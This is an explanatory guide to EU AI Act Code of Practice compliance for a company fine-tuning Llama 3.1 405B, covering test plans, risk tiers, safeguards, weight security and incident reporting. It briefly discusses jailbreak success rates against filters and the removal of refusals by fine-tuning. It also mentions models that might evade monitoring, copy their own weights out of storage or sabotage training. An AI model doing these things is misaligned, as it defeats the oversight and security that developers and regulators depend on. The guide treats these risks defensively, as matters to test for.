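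How useful outside evaluators are depends on the access they get. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, write that developers often give evaluators limited access, information and time, and that the Code doesn't specify what appropriate access means in practice. A fine-tuner can give evaluators its own weights and data, but it can't give them the original provider's training data if the provider has kept it secret.

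### Recording the results

Under the Code, the safety report to the AI Office has to include:

- all results relevant to the systemic risks, and how the company ran and scored each test;
- how it elicited the model's capabilities;
- a comparison of the risks with safeguards in place and with the model fully elicited;
- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation;
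- any available reports from outside evaluators, or the reasons for not using any.

The samples must be random so that the company can't show only the model's best answers, and the AI Office can ask for more samples. A fine-tuner should also record exactly which version of the weights it tested, because it may have dozens of nearly identical versions. METR (2025), an AI evaluation group, has released a free template for the safety framework that the Code requires, with headings for evaluation teams, resources and outside assessors.

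### A test plan for the Llama example

Suppose the company fine-tuning Llama has finished its 6-trillion-token run, given the model new instruction and safety training, and plans to sell access through its own servers. It compares this model with Meta's chat version of Llama 3.1 405B. The Code lists large enough samples and statistical power (the chance that a test will detect a real change) among the signs of a sound evaluation, but specifies no numbers for either.

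A standard approximation fills the gap. If the original model fails a test at rate p₁ and the modified model at rate p₂, the company needs about

$$n = 7.85 \cdot \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

prompts for each model. The 7.85 comes from two conventional choices, a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real change of that size. The same formula works for success rates in capability tests.

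The rates for the original model in this table are assumptions, which the company would replace with results from a small pilot.

| What the test measures | Size, per model | Original model | Smallest increase it would probably detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping with dangerous chemistry or biology requests | 3,000 prompts | 2% | to 3.1% |
| Helping with dangerous hacking requests | 1,000 prompts | 2% | to 4.2% |
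| Solving laboratory problems, without refusals | 1,000 questions | 40% | to 46% |
| Completing hacking tasks, without refusals | 100 tasks | 20% | to 38% |
| Giving misaligned answers to harmless questions | 1,000 questions | 0% | to 0.8% |
| Manipulating a simulated user | 500 conversations | 10% | to 16% |

The plan gives the most prompts to chemistry and biology because the new data is most likely to cause a change there. For loss of control, the company should add tasks in which the model acts on its own and has a chance to evade monitoring, since its answers to questions are weak evidence of what it would do. Half of the harmless questions should imitate the format and subject of the training data.

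The hacking tasks are the weakest part of the plan. With 100 tasks, the company would probably miss a rise in the success rate from 20% to 30%. Detecting a rise to 25% would take about 1,100 tasks, and good ones are expensive to build. Running each task several times gives a more reliable score for that task but doesn't add variety. Comparing the models task by task helps more, because both models will tend to fail at the same tasks, while the formula treats their results as unrelated.

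Increases in failure rates are also hard to detect in small categories. With 30 prompts per category, as in the study by Qi and colleagues, a failure rate of 2% in one category would have to rise to roughly 25% before the company could expect to notice.

A modified model may fail more often than the original even when testing finds no significant difference. If both models fail on 20 of 1,000 prompts, the modified model's true failure rate could still be about 1.2 percentage points higher than the original's. The company should decide before testing what increase it would consider serious, and then check whether the results rule out an increase that large.

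If the model refuses all 3,000 dangerous requests, its true failure rate is probably below 0.1%. But if each attempt independently has a 0.1% chance of success, an attacker who tries 1,000 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The company therefore also needs a red team to look for an approach that works every time, because the prompt set only measures how often the model fails on average.

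The tests need relatively little computing power. Even if each hacking task used a million tokens, running every test in the table on both models would take about 2 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the compute for the 6-trillion-token run. The main expense is writing good tests and checking answers by hand. An automatic grader reduces the cost of checking, but people should check a sample of its grades from both models, because a 2% error rate would hide the differences in the first two rows.

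The company also needs to plan when to test. The 34-day training run is long enough for a 20-business-day public call for outside evaluators. During the run, the company can do short automatic tests after each trillion tokens, which is about every six days. The Code calls for such lighter checks at set points, and they would show early if dangerous capabilities were rising fast. The main evaluation starts after the last training step and takes at least four more weeks. If the company retrains the model because of the results, it repeats the affected tests and all the refusal tests.

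### Common mistakes

Testing only the new skill isn't enough, since the most alarming changes in the insecure-code experiments had nothing to do with code. The company fine-tuning Llama will naturally measure whether its model has become better at chemistry, and may add a few questions about chemical weapons, but those tests could miss changes unrelated to chemistry.

Test questions can also leak into the training data. A collection of 6 trillion tokens of scientific text may well contain the public biology benchmarks, so a high score might only show that the model has memorised the answers. For one of its tests, OpenAI had scientists write up laboratory protocols that they had used themselves and that could not be found online. The resulting 156 questions are too few to detect small changes, but the model can't have seen them before.

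Under-elicitation often makes a model seem safer than it is. For example, the score falls if a tool crashes or a time limit cuts the model off. Under the Code, companies should provide enough engineering support to find such faults. Evaluators should read a sample of failed attempts to check whether the model lacked the ability or the test had broken.

Companies under time pressure may also test before the last training step. OpenAI ran its gpt-oss study on a near-final version, which it said had similar capabilities to the final one, though it warned that the figures were not exactly comparable with those for the release version. Testing early is defensible for capabilities, which a little extra training seldom transforms, but much riskier for refusals, because training on 100 harmless examples can make them collapse. A fine-tuner should rerun at least its refusal tests after changing the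 system prompt or the weights, including when it compresses the weights to run on cheaper chips. If it deliberately changes the model after release in a way that materially undermines its case that the risks are acceptable, the Code requires it to finish a new full assessment before customers get the new version.

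## Mitigating risks, securing the model and reporting incidents

A fine-tuner can use test results to decide whether to proceed only if it has already settled how much risk it would accept. Under the European Commission's Code of Practice, a company sets those limits in a safety framework and proceeds with its model only if the risks are acceptable. This applies to further development and internal use as well as release, so a bad result during a training run can oblige the company to pause the run.

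### Setting limits before the results arrive

The Code's main tool is the risk tier, a measurable level of dangerous capability. For each of the four risks that every signatory must assess, the company must define tiers, including at least one that its model has not reached. It must also describe the safeguards it would need at each tier and justify why a model with those safeguards would be acceptably safe.

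The company must approve its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission, and at least two weeks before release. The company fine-tuning Llama 3.1 405B must notify the Commission within two weeks of committing to its training run, so it has at most six weeks from that commitment to approve the framework. The run takes 34 days and the main tests take at least another four weeks, so the company will have to set its tiers before it sees most of the test results.

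The Code doesn't specify where companies should set the tiers. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) criticises it for giving too little guidance on turning such requirements into a working system. A company could set its top tier so high that none of its models would ever reach it. The main check on this is the AI Office, which receives the unredacted framework within five business days of its approval.

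A fine-tuner can borrow from existing documents. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) follows the Code closely, and *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice* found that most of the measures in a draft of the Code each had precedents in at least five companies' documents.

For biology, the Llama company might set these tiers (the figures are illustrative):

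| Tier | Laboratory problems solved, without refusals | Safeguards needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 50% | Refusal training |
| 2 | 50–65% | Also filters and account monitoring |
| 3 | Over 65%, the level of human experts | Also vetted customers only |
| 4 | Over 65%, and novices using the model can complete a full practice protocol | No release |

Suppose the original model solves 40% of the problems and the modified one 58%. A score of 58% alone would put the modified model in tier 2, but the Code requires a safety margin for weaknesses in the tests, later improvements in the model and safeguards that fail. With 1,000 questions, the sampling error is about 3 points either way. If better tools raised the score by 5 points in the last round of testing, more work might add another 5. Adding both to the score gives 66%, which is tier 3. The company should decide how to calculate the margin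 before testing, because otherwise it can choose a margin that gives the tier it wants.

Some frameworks contain "marginal-risk" clauses, which allow a company to go further than it otherwise would if competitors have released potentially unsafe systems. A fine-tuner might similarly argue that its model adds little danger because anyone can download a stronger one, such as Kimi K3. According to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*, the AI Office told signatories in July 2026 to use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. A fine-tuner would therefore have a weak case for relying on one for an ordinary product launch.

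The company can do less work on risks that its training didn't increase. The Code treats a model as "similarly safe or safer" for a particular risk if it scores no higher than a safe reference model on suitable benchmarks and the company knows of no other reason why the risk would be materially greater. Llama 3.1 405B is old enough to serve as the reference because Meta released it before the Code came out. But the company also needs enough insight into the reference model, and the weights alone may not provide that as long as Meta doesn't share the training data. The argument clearly won't work for biology, but if it works for hacking, the company doesn't need outside evaluators for that risk.

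### Who decides

The Code's Commitment 8 covers who in a company is responsible for managing systemic risk. The European Commission's October 2026 report on this commitment focuses on Measure 8.1, which it identifies as most in need of clarification. The measure divides the work into four responsibilities. Under the Code, a company is presumed to have met the measure if it assigns them roughly as follows.

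| Responsibility | Larger companies | Small and medium-sized companies |
|---|---|---|
| Overseeing risk management | A board committee or independent body | May be one board member |
| Managing the risks | Executives in charge of research or products | The same |
| Supporting and monitoring that work | An executive in charge of neither, such as a chief risk officer | At least one executive |
| Assuring the board that it is adequate | A head of internal audit or similar, with staff and outside help | The board itself, through periodic reviews |

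The small-company version doesn't require the monitoring executive to be independent of research and products. At a small fine-tuner, the head of research could therefore both push for a release and check whether it is safe. A start-up can't hire a separate executive for everything, but it could give the monitoring job to its general counsel or finance director at almost no cost.

G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, has a four-person governance board to oversee its frontier models. The members are its top lawyer, the person in charge of technology risk and two people in charge of responsible AI. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored G42 only 25% on having an executive risk officer, because its framework mentions related roles but no such officer. Still, none of the four appears to be responsible for research or sales, which would make the board more independent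 than the oversight at many small fine-tuners. All four are managers, so under the Code a member of the company's supervisory board would still have to oversee them.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) argues that internal auditors can check the model, the product around it and the company's decision-making together, and keep doing so as models change. A permanent audit team seems excessive for a company of forty people with one model. An outside review before release, with findings reported directly to the board, would probably be a better use of its money.

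The Code doesn't give any of these people a veto, so the framework should specify who settles a disagreement. The Code does require the board to oversee whether they have enough staff, money, information and computing power. To monitor risks effectively, an executive needs to be able to rerun a test without asking the head of research for permission.

### Changing the model itself

A fine-tuner's safeguards either change the model or control access to it. If the company publishes the weights, it loses nearly all of its access controls. The Code requires safeguards to be robust enough for the way the company releases the model, and the attacks they must resist include jailbreaks and further fine-tuning.

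Filtering removes dangerous material from the training data, such as papers on making a virus spread more easily. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on filtered text, then trying to teach them the missing material. The models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, over ten times as much as safeguards added after training could withstand. Filtering did not make the models worse at unrelated tasks. It is therefore the best candidate for a safeguard that survives a model's publication, although the models could still use dangerous information in the prompt.

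A fine-tuner can't expect the same result, because its model has already learned from the original provider's data. Filtering the 6 trillion new tokens only stops the Llama company from adding to that knowledge. But running a small classifier with 100 million parameters over all the new text would take only about 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP, less than 0.01% of the compute for the training run. Choosing what to remove is harder, since much of the dangerous material is also useful to legitimate biologists.

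Adding safety examples to the training data, such as dangerous requests followed by refusals, can limit the damage that fine-tuning does to a model's safety training. Qi and colleagues found in 2023 experiments that this helped but didn't fully restore the original level of safety. A fine-tuner can also retrain refusals after fine-tuning, and will have to after a run as long as this one. On the assumptions in the main example, training on 100 million tokens of safety examples costs less than $500 in compute. Paying biologists to write good examples costs far more, because the examples have to teach the model to refuse dangerous requests while still answering the ordinary microbiology questions that the company's customers need answered.

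Neither method protects published weights for long, because a little more training can remove the refusals again. A company that publishes its weights should judge the risk on the assumption that attackers will have a version without refusals.

### Controlling how people use the model

Filters on inputs and outputs are separate programs, often smaller AI models, that block dangerous requests and answers. The best-known test is in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). Out of 10,000 synthetic jailbreak attempts, 86% succeeded against an unprotected Claude model and 4.4% against the same model with filters. The filters increased the computation needed for answers by 23.7% and the refusal rate for ordinary users' requests by 0.38 percentage points. In a public challenge soon afterwards, four participants still got past all eight levels.

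The Llama company would probably see more false alarms than Anthropic did, because its ordinary customers routinely ask about pathogens. Filters also can't protect a model whose weights are published, since anyone running it on their own machines can leave the filters out.

Vetting limits access to customers whose identity and purpose the company has checked. The company can start with a few university and pharmaceutical laboratories and add others as it learns how the first ones use the model. It is hard to measure how well vetting works because the people it should stop won't take part in tests, but the company can submit fake applications and count how many its staff approve. Vetting suits a specialist product fairly well, since a real laboratory is easier to verify than an anonymous user of a general chatbot. Once the weights are public, only the licence terms restrict use, and someone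 planning an attack is unlikely to follow them.

The Code requires monitoring after the model's release. A company that runs the model on its own servers can look for suspicious patterns across many conversations, including requests that seem harmless individually. At the July 2026 meeting that CADE describes, the AI Office recommended analysing real use to supplement pre-release tests. Other methods in the Code include bug bounties and anonymous reporting channels.

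The company must also give enough outside evaluators free access to the model's most capable released version and to the matching version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as similarly safe. The company can't retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally can't delay the publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

If the company has published the weights, it can still watch forums, software repositories and known malware for signs of misuse, but it can't see private use or recall the copies. This is a strong reason to offer access through its own servers first, since it can still publish the weights later.

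### What a fine-tuner cannot undo

The lack of information that Williams and colleagues warn about makes risks harder to mitigate as well as to identify. The company modifying Llama doesn't know exactly what was in the 15.6 trillion tokens Meta used to train the original model. It can train the model not to discuss some of that material, or try to make it forget, but *Deep Ignorance* suggests that further training can undo such measures fairly easily. If the original model has a hidden flaw, the modified one may inherit it, and the company can only look for its effects.

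The European Commission's concession for models released before August 2025 is little help to a company fine-tuning a systemic-risk model. It says that providers need not retrain those older models or make them unlearn data where this is impossible for past actions. Providers must explain the problem in their copyright policy and training-data summary, which suggests that the concession is about data rights and not dangerous capabilities. It also doesn't cover a newly released modification. If the inherited risk is too high and no safeguard reduces it enough, the company's remaining option under the Code is not to release the modified model.

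### Securing the weights

Article 55 requires adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. To follow the Code, a company first defines which attackers it has to keep out. These must include insiders and an outside group comparable to ten experienced professionals who have several months, up to €1 million and good existing tools, but start without access to the company. The Code also treats the model itself as a possible insider that might copy its own weights or sabotage training.

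The required measures include a register of every device that stores the weights, strong encryption, background checks on people who can access the weights, and isolated environments for running the model. The company must check at least every six months who has access to the weights. It can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same aim. A fine-tuner that rents its chips can't guard the data centre itself, so its cloud provider will need to do this under contract.

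The security duty under the Code ends when the company publishes or securely deletes the weights. Models are also exempt if their capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one model that anyone can download, presumably because thieves gain little from stealing a model worse than one they can get for free. A model exactly as capable as the downloadable one isn't exempt.

Kimi K3 is probably better than the modified Llama at most things, but the company has spent at least $16 million trying to make its model better at biology and chemistry. The Code doesn't specify whether to compare models overall or one capability at a time, but it does call for interpretation in light of its purpose, which is to reduce systemic risk. The exemption should therefore apply only if a single open model is better at everything relevant to systemic risk. If the modified Llama beats every open model at solving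 laboratory problems, it needs full protection, even if it is bad at hacking.

Article 55 itself contains no such exemption. A company that doesn't rely on the Code would have to argue that light security is adequate for a model that gives thieves nothing new.

### Reporting serious incidents

A provider must report serious incidents to the AI Office, and to national authorities where appropriate, "without undue delay". The European Commission's Code turns this into deadlines for an initial report.

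| What the model directly or indirectly led to | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including stolen or self-exfiltrated weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

The reporting period starts when the company learns that its model was involved in the incident, or was reasonably likely to have been. Weekends appear to count, because the Code uses business days elsewhere but not here.

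The Act defines a serious incident only for AI systems. As DLA Piper (2025) quotes it, the definition covers death, serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights obligations, and serious harm to property or the environment. In its guidelines, the European Commission applies the same list to models and adds serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of a model's weights and "self-exfiltration", where the model copies its own weights out of secure storage. A company that loses control of its model's weights therefore has to report it even if nobody has used them to cause harm. If the only problem is that a customer got past the filters and the company closed the account in time, that is a near miss. The company doesn't have to report it, but should investigate and may have to update its risk assessment.

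For unresolved incidents, the company sends an update at least every four weeks. A final report, with an analysis of the causes, is due within 60 days of resolving the incident. The company keeps its records for at least five years. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* describes the reporting form the Commission published in November 2025. These reports are separate from those on high-risk systems under Article 73, for which the European Commission (2025) drafted guidance that expressly excludes incidents involving models.

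A fine-tuner should report within the deadline even if it doesn't yet know whether its own training caused the harm. The Code allows it to file the initial report before analysing the causes, and reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing.

### What the Llama company can do about its biology score

The modified model scored 58%, or 66% with the safety margin, which is just inside tier 3. Retraining refusals is necessary but not enough, because the company's own framework also demands filters, account monitoring and vetted customers at that level. It has these choices:

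| Choice | Main cost | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Sell only to vetted laboratories, with filters and monitoring | Fewer customers, and perhaps a quarter more computing per answer | Red-teamers can't reliably beat the filters, and fake applicants fail the vetting |
| Redo the last 2 trillion tokens with filtered data | $5–8 million and 11 days, plus new tests | The score with its margin falls to 65% or less |
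| Redo the whole run with filtered data | $16–25 million and 34 days, plus new tests | The same |
| Publish the weights | No way to recall them | The score stays under 50% after determined attempts to retrain the dangerous skills |
| Cancel the release | All the expected revenue | None |

Publishing the weights requires the lower score because tier 2 already depends on filters and monitoring, which don't work on published weights. The original model scored 40%, or 48% with the same margin, so the company's training can have improved the model very little if the weights are to be published.

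Redoing the last third of the run with filtered data could put the model in tier 2. If the score rose evenly by 18 points over 6 trillion tokens, going back 2 trillion would lower it to about 52%. Adding the margin gives about 60%, which is in tier 2, as long as the filtered data doesn't raise the score again. The short automatic tests after each trillion tokens would show whether the rise was even. The company would also need a saved copy of the model from 2 trillion tokens before the end of the run.

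But the company's customers are also paying for the model's ability to solve laboratory problems. Selling to vetted laboratories preserves that ability and avoids paying for more training, so it is probably the best first step. The company should keep the weights private and fully secured, whatever it hopes to do with them later.

The company could also test whether the raised score reflects real danger. In an uplift study, novices attempt a safe laboratory task, some with the modified model and others with only the internet and the original model. By the formula used for the test plan, detecting a rise in success from 10% to 30% takes about 60 people in each group. If the study showed convincingly that the modified model adds little, that would be good evidence for revising the tiers before the next release. Using it to move the current model down a tier is harder to defend, because the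 company would be changing its limits after seeing a score it didn't like.

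## Showing compliance through the Code of Practice, standards or other means

After testing its model and choosing its safeguards, a fine-tuner has to show the AI Office that it has met its obligations. It has the same options as OpenAI or Google, because Articles 53(4) and 55(2) of the Act apply to every provider. It can follow the Code of Practice, comply with a harmonised standard or prove compliance by other adequate means. There is no harmonised standard for general-purpose models yet, so for now a fine-tuner can choose only between the Code and other means.

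### What each route proves

Following a harmonised standard would give a company the strongest protection, because it would create a presumption of conformity. The European Commission explains that this presumption puts the burden of proof on the authorities, so the AI Office would have to show that the company had not met its obligations.

A company that follows the Code is not presumed to comply with the Act. The Code's objectives include a warning that following it "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". The benefits are mostly practical. Under its guidelines, the European Commission will focus on checking whether the company keeps to the Code, and it may count the company's commitments in its favour when setting a fine. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny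 and smaller fines, but the guidelines don't guarantee smaller fines.

A company that shows compliance by other means must report its measures to the AI Office and explain why they are adequate. The Commission suggests a gap analysis that compares the company's measures with those in the Code. The company may also get more requests for information and for access to its model, because the AI Office knows less about how it works. The Commission mentions requests for information about modifications made throughout a model's life, so a fine-tuner that releases new versions every few weeks could spend a lot of time answering them.

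The Code is the benchmark even for companies that reject it. According to Mätzler, the AI Office's first information requests showed that it expected providers to have signed the Code or to have complied with its three chapters in another way. A company can still argue that a particular measure is unnecessary for its model, but it must make that argument itself.

Articles 53(4) and 55(2) expressly let providers use codes of practice to demonstrate compliance, and the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is adequate for this purpose. The same articles require any provider that doesn't adhere to an "approved" code to demonstrate compliance by other means, and in 2026 lawmakers removed the Commission's power to approve a code by implementing act. A strict reading of "approved" would now prevent anyone from relying on the Code, which can't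 be right because it would contradict the express permission to use codes.

### Signing the Code

The European Commission says any provider or "potential future provider" can sign the Code, with no deadline. The company fine-tuning Llama 3.1 405B could therefore sign as soon as it commits to its training run. A senior executive signs a form, and the company can withdraw at any time. The AI Office will review the Code at least every two years, so the first review is due by July 2027. Signatories can then decide whether to sign the new version.

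The Code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. A company can sign some chapters and not others, but it must then show compliance with the remaining duties by other means. The Commission describes opting out of whole chapters, not single commitments, so a company can't sign the safety and security chapter while rejecting one of its measures.

Signing only the safety chapter could suit a fine-tuner, since its documentation and copyright duties cover only its modification and are fairly easy to meet without the Code. A company that wants to rely on a narrow reading of Article 55 might instead sign the transparency and copyright chapters and argue its own case on safety.

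In the first year, the AI Office was lenient towards signatories that hadn't yet carried out every commitment. The Commission said this was because the Code was new. It has enforced the duties in full since 2 August 2026, so a fine-tuner that signs now should be ready to comply.

A company could also follow the Code without signing it. It would then be showing compliance through other means, but its gap analysis would be short because there would be few gaps. It would probably still get more questions than a signatory.

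### The Framework and the Model Report

The safety chapter has ten commitments. Five cover the testing and safeguards described in the previous two sections: identifying risks, analysing them, deciding whether they are acceptable, making the model safer and securing it. Two cover responsibilities within the company and serious incidents. The remaining three concern documents, mainly the safety framework (which the Code calls the Framework) and the safety report on each model (the Model Report).

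| | Framework | Model Report |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | How the company manages systemic risk | One model and the reasons for releasing it |
| Main contents | Risk tiers, the safeguards for each tier, when to run interim tests, who is responsible | Test results, safeguards, why the risks are acceptable and what would change that conclusion |
| When the AI Office gets it | Within five business days of the company approving it | By the model's release |
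| Regular review | At least every 12 months after release | At least every six months for the company's most capable models, with exceptions |

Both documents are better suited to a company that trains its own models than to one that modifies someone else's. In the Framework, the company has to estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of its models has reached. For a fine-tuner, that date depends largely on when another company releases a stronger model. The European Commission's Code allows date ranges, probabilities and estimates made jointly with other providers, so the fine-tuner could give a wide range and explain what the timing depends on.

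In the Model Report, the company must describe in general terms how it developed the model, including the training data. The Llama company can describe its own 6 trillion tokens, but it can only repeat what Meta has published about the original 15.6 trillion. The company must also explain how the model differs from other models it has put on the market. It should compare the model with the original too, because this is the most useful comparison a fine-tuner can offer, although the Code doesn't explicitly require it.

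The Model Report also covers how the company wants the model to behave, including its system prompt, and how it plans to develop the model over the next six months. A company can refer to information it has already given the AI Office, but this doesn't seem to let a fine-tuner refer to the original provider's report, which it may never have seen.

If the Model Report isn't ready, the company can release the model and send the full report up to 15 business days later. It can do this only if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith and it first provides an interim report with its reasons for going ahead. The company must still finish its full risk assessment before release.

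A fine-tuner that releases one model and doesn't change it afterwards may not need the six-monthly updates, because the Code waives them if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools haven't changed. It still has to update the report if something undermines its safety argument, such as a serious incident or a better test that reveals a missed capability. It has to keep its more detailed records for at least ten years after release.

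The company being held to account supplies all these documents itself. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter that makes this criticism of the wider rules. The letter's signatories, including the AI researcher Stuart Russell, want the EU to be able to verify companies' claims about compute and test results. A company that fine-tunes an open-weight model is somewhat easier to check, since the AI Office could download the original model and compare it with the fine-tuned one.

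### Relief for smaller companies

Article 56(5) of the Act (reproduced by activeMind.legal) requires reporting commitments to reflect differences in size and capacity between companies. In EU law, a small or medium-sized company has fewer than 250 staff and either a turnover of no more than €50 million or a balance sheet of no more than €43 million. The Code extends its concessions to small mid-caps, which are somewhat larger. A parent company's staff and turnover usually count too, so a start-up owned by a large company rarely qualifies.

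A start-up that has spent $16 million on training could be small enough to use the Code's allowances for smaller companies. It could then put less detail in its Model Report, as far as its size makes this necessary, use the simpler allocation of responsibilities, and ask the AI Office for help with outside evaluators.

Small companies must still test their models and have safeguards. Under the Code's principle of proportionality, the more serious the risk, the more closely a company has to examine it and the more detail it has to provide. A company of forty people whose model is good at designing pathogens can write a shorter report than Google, but it has to test the model at least as rigorously.

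Lawmakers amended the Act in July 2026 to give smaller companies more relief. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes the amendment as simplifying documentation for small and medium-sized companies and small mid-caps. But its only change to the chapter on general-purpose models concerned the approval of codes, so it doesn't reduce a fine-tuner's obligations under Articles 53 and 55.

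Two passages in the guidelines may be more useful. The Commission plans to take into account that outside evaluators are still developing their methods. It also promises particular consideration for companies that had never released a systemic-risk model before August 2025, a group that includes nearly every fine-tuner. But that second passage is about companies that were already training or planning a model then, so a company that starts a project in late 2026 can cite it but shouldn't depend on it.

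### Using a safe reference model

A company of any size can also reduce its work on a particular risk by showing that its model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a safe reference model. If the company shows this for every risk it has identified, it can skip both the six-monthly updates and the outside evaluators. It still needs a Framework, a Model Report and a justification for the comparison. METR (2025) includes a section on such comparisons in its free Framework template.

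#### Can another company's model be the reference?

Another company's model can be the reference, subject to three conditions. The first is that either its provider put it on the market before the Code was published on 10 July 2025, or the model has been through the Code's full risk process and the AI Office has received its Model Report.

Llama 3.1 405B is old enough to meet this condition. Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Meta's Muse Spark Open came out in 2026, and neither company has signed the Code. Unless Moonshot and Meta went through the same process voluntarily, fine-tuners can't use these models as references. This is unfortunate, because a company starting a project today would probably prefer to fine-tune a newer model.

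The second condition is that the company has "sufficient visibility" into the reference model's characteristics, such as its architecture, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards. The Code assumes this visibility for models the company developed itself and for models about which it has everything it needs for a full risk assessment, including the weights. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* interprets the Code as acknowledging that providers typically have such information only for their own models, with possible exceptions.

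The company fine-tuning Llama doesn't have Meta's training data, so it can't rely on the assumption. It could still argue that it knows enough about the model, because it can see the architecture and measure the model's capabilities and tendencies, and training data isn't among the characteristics the Code lists. But that list is only illustrative, and the Code requires a wider safety margin where information is missing. The argument is reasonable, but the company should put it to the AI Office before cancelling any outside tests.

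The third condition is that there is no other good reason to think the reference model's risks are unacceptable. If this changes, for example because researchers discover a dangerous ability in Llama 3.1 405B, the company has six months to find another reference model or do the work it had skipped.

#### Comparing the two models

Besides comparing benchmark scores and other known differences, the company has to check that the new model creates no materially different risk scenario. The Llama company has an advantage here because it sells access to its version through servers it controls, whereas anyone can download the original and remove its safeguards.

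The benchmark condition is harder to meet than it looks because the modified model must not score higher on any benchmark. If the two models are equally good at hacking and the company runs five benchmarks, the modified model would score higher on at least one by chance about 97% of the time. The Code allows a "negligible margin of error" but doesn't define it.

With a margin of 2 percentage points and 1,000 questions per benchmark, of which both models can solve 20%, the modified model still has about a 50% chance of exceeding the margin on at least one benchmark. With 3,000 questions per benchmark, the chance falls to about 13%. These figures assume the models' results are independent, so the real chance would be lower if both tend to fail the same questions. The company should use large automatic benchmarks and choose its margin before it sees the scores.

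After its first release, the company can use its own earlier version as the reference instead of the model it started from, and it knows that version much better. If the Llama company later makes a version that is better at chemistry but no better at hacking or manipulation, it might need outside evaluators only for chemical and biological risks. A fine-tuner will probably save more on its second release than on its first.

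### Who signed and who wrote the Code

Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported 26 initial signatories. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories in September 2026, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI. Some of the first 26 must have left the list, and may have withdrawn, merged or closed.

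Meta refused to sign the Code of Practice. xAI is the only partial signatory. It signed just the chapter on safety and security (Reuters, *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, 2025), so it has to show by other means that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright. Neither Moonshot AI nor DeepSeek is on the list of signatories, so the developers of several of the strongest open-weight models are outside the Code.

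None of the Code of Practice's signatories appears to mainly fine-tune other companies' systemic-risk models, and Cursor isn't on the list. A fine-tuner that signs will therefore have few examples to follow. The large developers' published frameworks are written for companies that control the whole training process.

In 2024 Bertuzzi saw no sign that anyone would involve fine-tuners in writing the codes. The drafting was fairly open. According to the European Commission, it involved more than 1,400 participants from industry, universities, civil society and other groups. Thirteen independent experts led the work over three rounds of consultation, with more than 1,600 written submissions and 40 workshops. The Commission doesn't report how many participants were fine-tuners. It did consult "downstream providers" on its guidelines, but in the Act that term means companies that build models into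 AI systems, and many of them never change a model's weights.

The Code's safety chapter mostly treats fine-tuners as third parties. It says signatories should cooperate with "downstream modifiers" and tell them how to report incidents, but it has no special measures for a signatory that is itself a modifier. A fine-tuner that signs could raise this in the Signatory Taskforce, a group chaired by the AI Office that discusses how to apply the Code.

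### Harmonised standards are not ready

Article 40 of the Act allows the Commission to request standards for general-purpose models that cover the duties in Articles 53 to 55 (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*). But the standards under way are for high-risk AI systems. The Commission's request to the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC covers ten areas, such as data quality and human oversight, all concerning AI systems rather than models.

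MLex's *EU’s wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air* reports that the Commission is delaying work on standards for general-purpose models so that it can test the Code first. This order is sensible because methods for testing dangerous capabilities are changing quickly and a standard is harder to revise than a code. But companies will have to wait longer for a presumption of conformity.

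The high-risk standards give an idea of how long the process takes. CEN and CENELEC set up their joint AI committee in June 2021. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes exceptional measures, adopted in October 2025, to have the standards available by the end of 2026, including a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The Commission still has to review each standard after it is published, and companies get the presumption of conformity only once the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. A fine-tuner planning a release in 2027 should assume that no standard will be ready.

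The Commission can also write its own technical rules, called common specifications, if the standards bodies are late or do poor work. It has to make a standardisation request first, so this isn't a quick alternative either.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST documents

Some companies are already certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management systems. For certification, an auditor checks whether the company has policies, assigned responsibilities and regular reviews for its use of AI. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework and related guidance, which companies use to organise their work on AI risks.

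Neither ISO/IEC 42001 nor NIST's AI Risk Management Framework gives a presumption of conformity. Only a European standard whose reference is published in the Official Journal can do that, and NIST is an American agency. European standards bodies can adopt an ISO standard in full, but the Commission asked for a new quality management standard for high-risk systems because the aims and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 don't match the Act's. The mismatch is greater for systemic-risk models, because a company can have excellent management procedures and still have a dangerous model.

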